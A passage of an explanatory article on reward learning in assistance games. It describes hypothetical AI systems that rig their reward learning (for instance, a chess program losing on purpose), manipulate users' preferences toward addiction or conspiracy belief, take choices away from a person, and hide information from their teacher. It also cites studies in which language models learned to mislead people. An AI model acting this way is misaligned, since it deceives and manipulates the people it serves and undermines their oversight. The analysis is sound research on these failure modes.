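| Reverses the sign of the reward, then acts like the planner above | The reward function above with its sign reversed | She wants the opposite of her apparent goals |

Seeing the teacher in new surroundings often reduces the ambiguity in ordinary IRL, but it does not reduce this ambiguity, because every row already accounts for what she would do everywhere. Asking her does not resolve it either, because her answer is another action that the planner has to account for.

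Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. A robot that assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot protect itself against large losses. Suppose it must either bring the teacher a biscuit or withhold it. One choice is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the robot cannot tell which. The wrong choice loses 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. In general, for every policy the robot might follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

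Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can generate her policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the first three rows add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. The pairs in the last two rows differ only by two minus signs, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

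The sensible explanation in the fourth row probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and what counts as a mistake. People's judgements about this vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The whole argument also depends on using a programming language that was not designed to favour one answer.

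Inference is still possible. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and lapses, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a designer has to supply them because the robot cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

Knowing how somebody reaches a decision can also help. In one example, Alice almost certainly has a better poker hand than Bob, but he bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. These two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is right from her reasoning, but only if they knew which part of it was about the cards.

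### Adding assumptions about mistakes

One response is to build what psychologists know about human error into the robot's model of the teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value after a short delay and then loses value more slowly. A common formula divides each reward by 1 + its delay in hours.

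Suppose a biscuit gives the teacher 5 units of pleasure at once and 8 units of discomfort an hour later. At four o'clock the biscuit seems worth 5 − 8/2 = 1, so she eats it. At nine in the morning it seems worth 5/8 − 8/9 ≈ −0.26, so she asks the robot to hide the jar. A Boltzmann model would have to treat one of these choices as random error. The hyperbolic model explains both with a single reward function, in which the biscuit has a total value of −3. But the robot should hide the jar only if this undiscounted total is what matters to her, and assuming that it is would also be a normative assumption.

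Another reply is to learn the planner from data. In an interview on AXRP, Rohin Shah described an attempt to use deep learning to discover people's biases instead of assuming them. Such work still needs an assumption, but one that is easier to defend. It can start from a planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adjust it to fit, or it can train on tasks where the researchers know the person's reward. Psychologists do something similar when they pay participants for correct answers and assume that the participants want the money.

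Combining several kinds of feedback, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues do in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), helps with more ordinary errors. A comparison can correct the impression left by a clumsy demonstration, because the teacher can say which path she prefers without being good with a joystick. But it cannot rule out the last row of the table, because a teacher who systematically acted against her own goals would also answer the questions backwards.

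A robot can also check whether any of its hypotheses fit. Suppose the teacher paces between tiles 3 and 2 of the hallway while on the phone, taking ten steps, and the robot expects her to want either coffee or tea. A robot that fixes β at 1 compares only the two drinks, and its probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.66, even though her pacing has nothing to do with either drink. A robot that also considers β = 0, meaning that she steps at random, finds that this explains her path about 31 times as well as wanting coffee does and 60 times as well as wanting tea. It can then stop drawing conclusions and ask her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise expect a robot that sees an action very unlikely under every goal to lose confidence and do nothing.

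This check works only when the wrong explanation fits badly. All five rows of the table fit perfectly, so the check would not flag any of them.

### Teachers who are still learning what they like

A model of error is also wrong if the teacher does not yet know her own preferences. Chan and colleagues studied this case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between options and discovers their rewards by trying them. The robot sees which option the teacher chooses but not how much she enjoys it. If it assumes she already knows her preferences, it could leave her worse off than no robot at all.

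Chan and colleagues also found that a person who does better alone is not always easier to help. Suppose the teacher likes green tea on 90% of days and black tea on 50%. She orders the same tea again if she liked the last cup and switches if she did not. Alone, she ends up with green tea five days out of six and enjoys 83% of her cups. Her rule is crude, but the robot can infer from each order whether she liked the previous cup. It can soon estimate both percentages and serve green tea every day, so she enjoys 90% of her cups.

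A more methodical person might try each tea several times and then stick with the one she liked better. Without the robot's help, she would usually do better than a less methodical person. But if bad luck led her to settle on black tea, her later orders would give the robot little evidence that she had made a mistake.

The robot can use either person's orders only if it knows how that person learns. It must then estimate what she believes about every option, and these estimates quickly become too complicated to track exactly. Chan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with a memory to choose the robot's actions. The learners it helped were simple programs, and real people may change how they explore once they have a helper.

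### Steering the lesson towards an easy reward

In all these cases, the robot at least tries to learn the right reward function. Armstrong and Leike suggested in a 2016 workshop paper that it might not. A robot that maximises whatever reward function it will eventually learn can get more reward by doing the task better, or by learning a function that is easier to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is harder and earns only 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because that yields 10 rather than 1.

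Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is the worse action for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

They define two properties that a good learning process might have:

- **Unriggable.** The reward function that the learner can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows.
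- **Uninfluenceable.** Some fact about the environment, outside the learner's control, fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the learner only gathers evidence about that fact.

If both parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same thing from either parent. If the parents instead answer independently, each with an even chance of saying "banker", the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

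Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. For example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that the program is rewarded for white winning is one half, so the process is unriggable. The program will swap the rewards and lose on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

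Armstrong and colleagues then turned the career example into a small grid. The money was one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. An ordinary learner gave each career a probability of one half until it received its first answer, which it then adopted. A counterfactual learner pursued the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

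| Expected answers | Type of process | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
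| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict that either parent would answer "doctor". But as long as it does not ask, the money still counts for half of 10, more than the stethoscope could bring. In the first row, it takes a detour to get an answer it can already predict. These results follow from the definitions, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not show how often it would occur in real systems.

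### What the two conditions cost

An unriggable learner that maximises expected reward never sacrifices reward with certainty. But the designer has to make sure that no policy can shift the expected result of the learning process after any sequence of events. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This requirement therefore conflicts with the wish to correct a robot's goals after switching it on.

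Uninfluenceability requires the designer to settle even more in advance by specifying which fact determines the reward. If that fact is a parent's answer, the robot needs definitions of "parent" and "asking". A counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. For example, a robot could pursue the goal that somebody would have written in a note in an hour's time if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot then gains nothing by forging the note, but it has to work out what the person would have written.

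Uninfluenceability does not guarantee a sensible goal either. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, though the latter may use strange reward functions. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also make the chess program lose on purpose.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggests a simpler solution, in which the robot chooses each action using its current estimate of the reward function and updates that estimate only afterwards. This removes the incentive to plan manipulation. But a robot that ignores its future updates also sees no benefit in asking questions, so it loses the main advantage of an assistance game. Its current estimate may also already reflect its earlier influence.

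### What a fixed reward parameter prevents

In an assistance game, θ is fixed before the robot first acts. The teacher's words and actions are effects of θ, so the robot can change them without changing θ. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable if the robot's model is right.

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that assistance games would still lead to manipulation. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that a robot which updates by Bayes' rule has no incentive to manipulate if the person's values do not depend on its actions. Jessica Taylor gave an example in which a robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to a person liking heroin. The drug is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they dislike it. The robot expects them to report their preference correctly with probability 0.8, whether or not they receive the drug.

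The robot therefore expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which would raise its belief to 0.32/0.44 = 0.73. Otherwise its belief would fall to 0.08/0.56 = 0.14. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.4, the same as its current belief. Giving the drug has an expected reward of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the robot does not give it.

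The model in this example is wrong, because somebody who has become addicted may ask for more regardless of what they wanted before. The error is harmless as long as the robot uses the same model to predict what people will say and to interpret it. Suppose instead that the robot still interprets requests with this model but predicts them with a more accurate one, in which anyone who receives the drug will ask for more with probability 0.95. The robot then expects its belief to rise to 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.70 on average. By its own estimate, giving the drug is now worth about 0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 5 = 2, so the robot gives the drug.

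Taylor and Christiano considered such a combination of two models strange, and Taylor knew of nobody who had proposed it. But a system could acquire something similar by accident if it learns by trial and error which actions win approval, and its designers treat approval as evidence of what people wanted all along. The system would then have an accurate way to produce the evidence but interpret it naively.

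Armstrong replied that this was not his argument. He too separated a model that predicts behaviour from one that infers preferences, but he denied that the two had to contradict each other. A robot that assumes people are rational could fit the predicted behaviour with a reward function such as "likes heroin if forced to take it". *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* develops this point. If a reward function can depend on the whole history, the robot can describe a manipulated person as someone who always had a single, compound preference. Its learning then has no formal flaw, but in practice it chooses which half of that preference the person will pursue. A fixed θ protects the teacher only if the robot excludes such descriptions from its candidates for θ or assigns them very low probability.

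Even a robot with the right θ may have reason to take over. If the teacher sometimes acts against her own reward function, the robot can increase her reward by taking the choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formal model does not yet represent self-determination, so it includes no penalty for taking away her choice unless the reward function contains one.

### When preferences change

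People's preferences change, and a robot may be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that θ can change at every step, partly in response to the system's actions. Here θ covers anything that affects how a person judges events, including beliefs and moods.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates seeing one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates the next at 100. If the system scores each step by his preferences at that moment, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, the best policy under this scoring is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

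Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, and an assistance game with a fixed θ does much the same. But if he is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he later loses interest by himself. Scoring by initial preferences can also reward a change that the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though that life scores −10 per step by his new preferences.

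Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, or make the person unhappy later |
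| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on them |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May leave almost nothing for the system to do |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
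| All those the person might come to have, none of which may be worse served than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to persuade the user gradually, but it may show clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid because clickbait erodes the user's trust.

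These examples are small, and the researchers chose the numbers. More fundamentally, as they point out, the same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one. If "conspiracy theories" were relabelled "difficult music", many people would want the system to persist. The designer cannot distinguish manipulation from education by the mathematics alone, and so again has to supply a normative assumption.

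Existing systems resemble several rows of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks score each recommendation by the user's state of mind at the time. RLHF often asks people to compare responses after reading them, which is closer to the second row, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models flatter people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites two experimental studies from that year in which language models learned to mislead people when researchers optimised the models for human feedback. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described approval as a problematic target because it tends to neglect a decision's later effects.

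### When the teacher sees only part of the world

Emmons and colleagues return to a fixed θ and a robot that shares the teacher's reward, but drop the assumption that both players see everything. They ask whether such a robot would ever interfere with what the teacher sees. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her more information. They find three reasons a robot might interfere.

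The robot may also interfere with what the teacher sees in order to communicate something more important. Suppose it knows that the milk has gone off but can only switch the fridge light on or off. If they both understand that no light means bad milk, switching it off hides the shelves, which lowers her reward by 1 because she picks a worse snack, but raises it by 5 because she avoids the milk. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot doesn't interfere, if interference is judged by its whole policy rather than by its individual actions. But that pair may depend on a convention that no real person would guess. In their experimental model, the robot had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information.

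A robot may also hide information from the teacher to find out what she likes. Suppose she has two tins of coffee. Her favourite is worth 3 to her and the other 2, but one tin is stale, which subtracts 2. If she can read the dates, she always takes the fresh tin, and the robot learns nothing about her taste. If the robot covers the dates, she takes her favourite. She loses 1 if that tin is stale, or 0.5 on average. The robot then knows which coffee to buy, so she gains an average of 0.5 on every later tin. Hiding the dates leaves her better off overall from the second later tin onwards. The researchers prove that this incentive disappears if she can tell the robot what she prefers, or if she plays optimally instead of considering only her immediate reward.

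They avoid the word "deception" because a teacher who knows the robot's policy will be less certain about the world, but not systematically wrong. A teacher who takes what she sees at face value, or who has the kind of wrong model of the robot discussed earlier, can still be misled.

The third reason comes from the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the teacher always prefers coffee to tea, by 1 on half of all days and by 7 on the rest, and that β = 1. If she knows which kind of day it is, she picks tea by mistake on 27% of the days when the difference is 1 and almost never on the others, for an average loss of 0.14. If the robot hides this information from her, she acts on the average difference of 4 and picks tea on only 1.8% of days, for an average loss of 0.07. A robot that trusts the formula will therefore hide the information. If she does not make mistakes in the way the formula predicts, hiding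 it does not help her.
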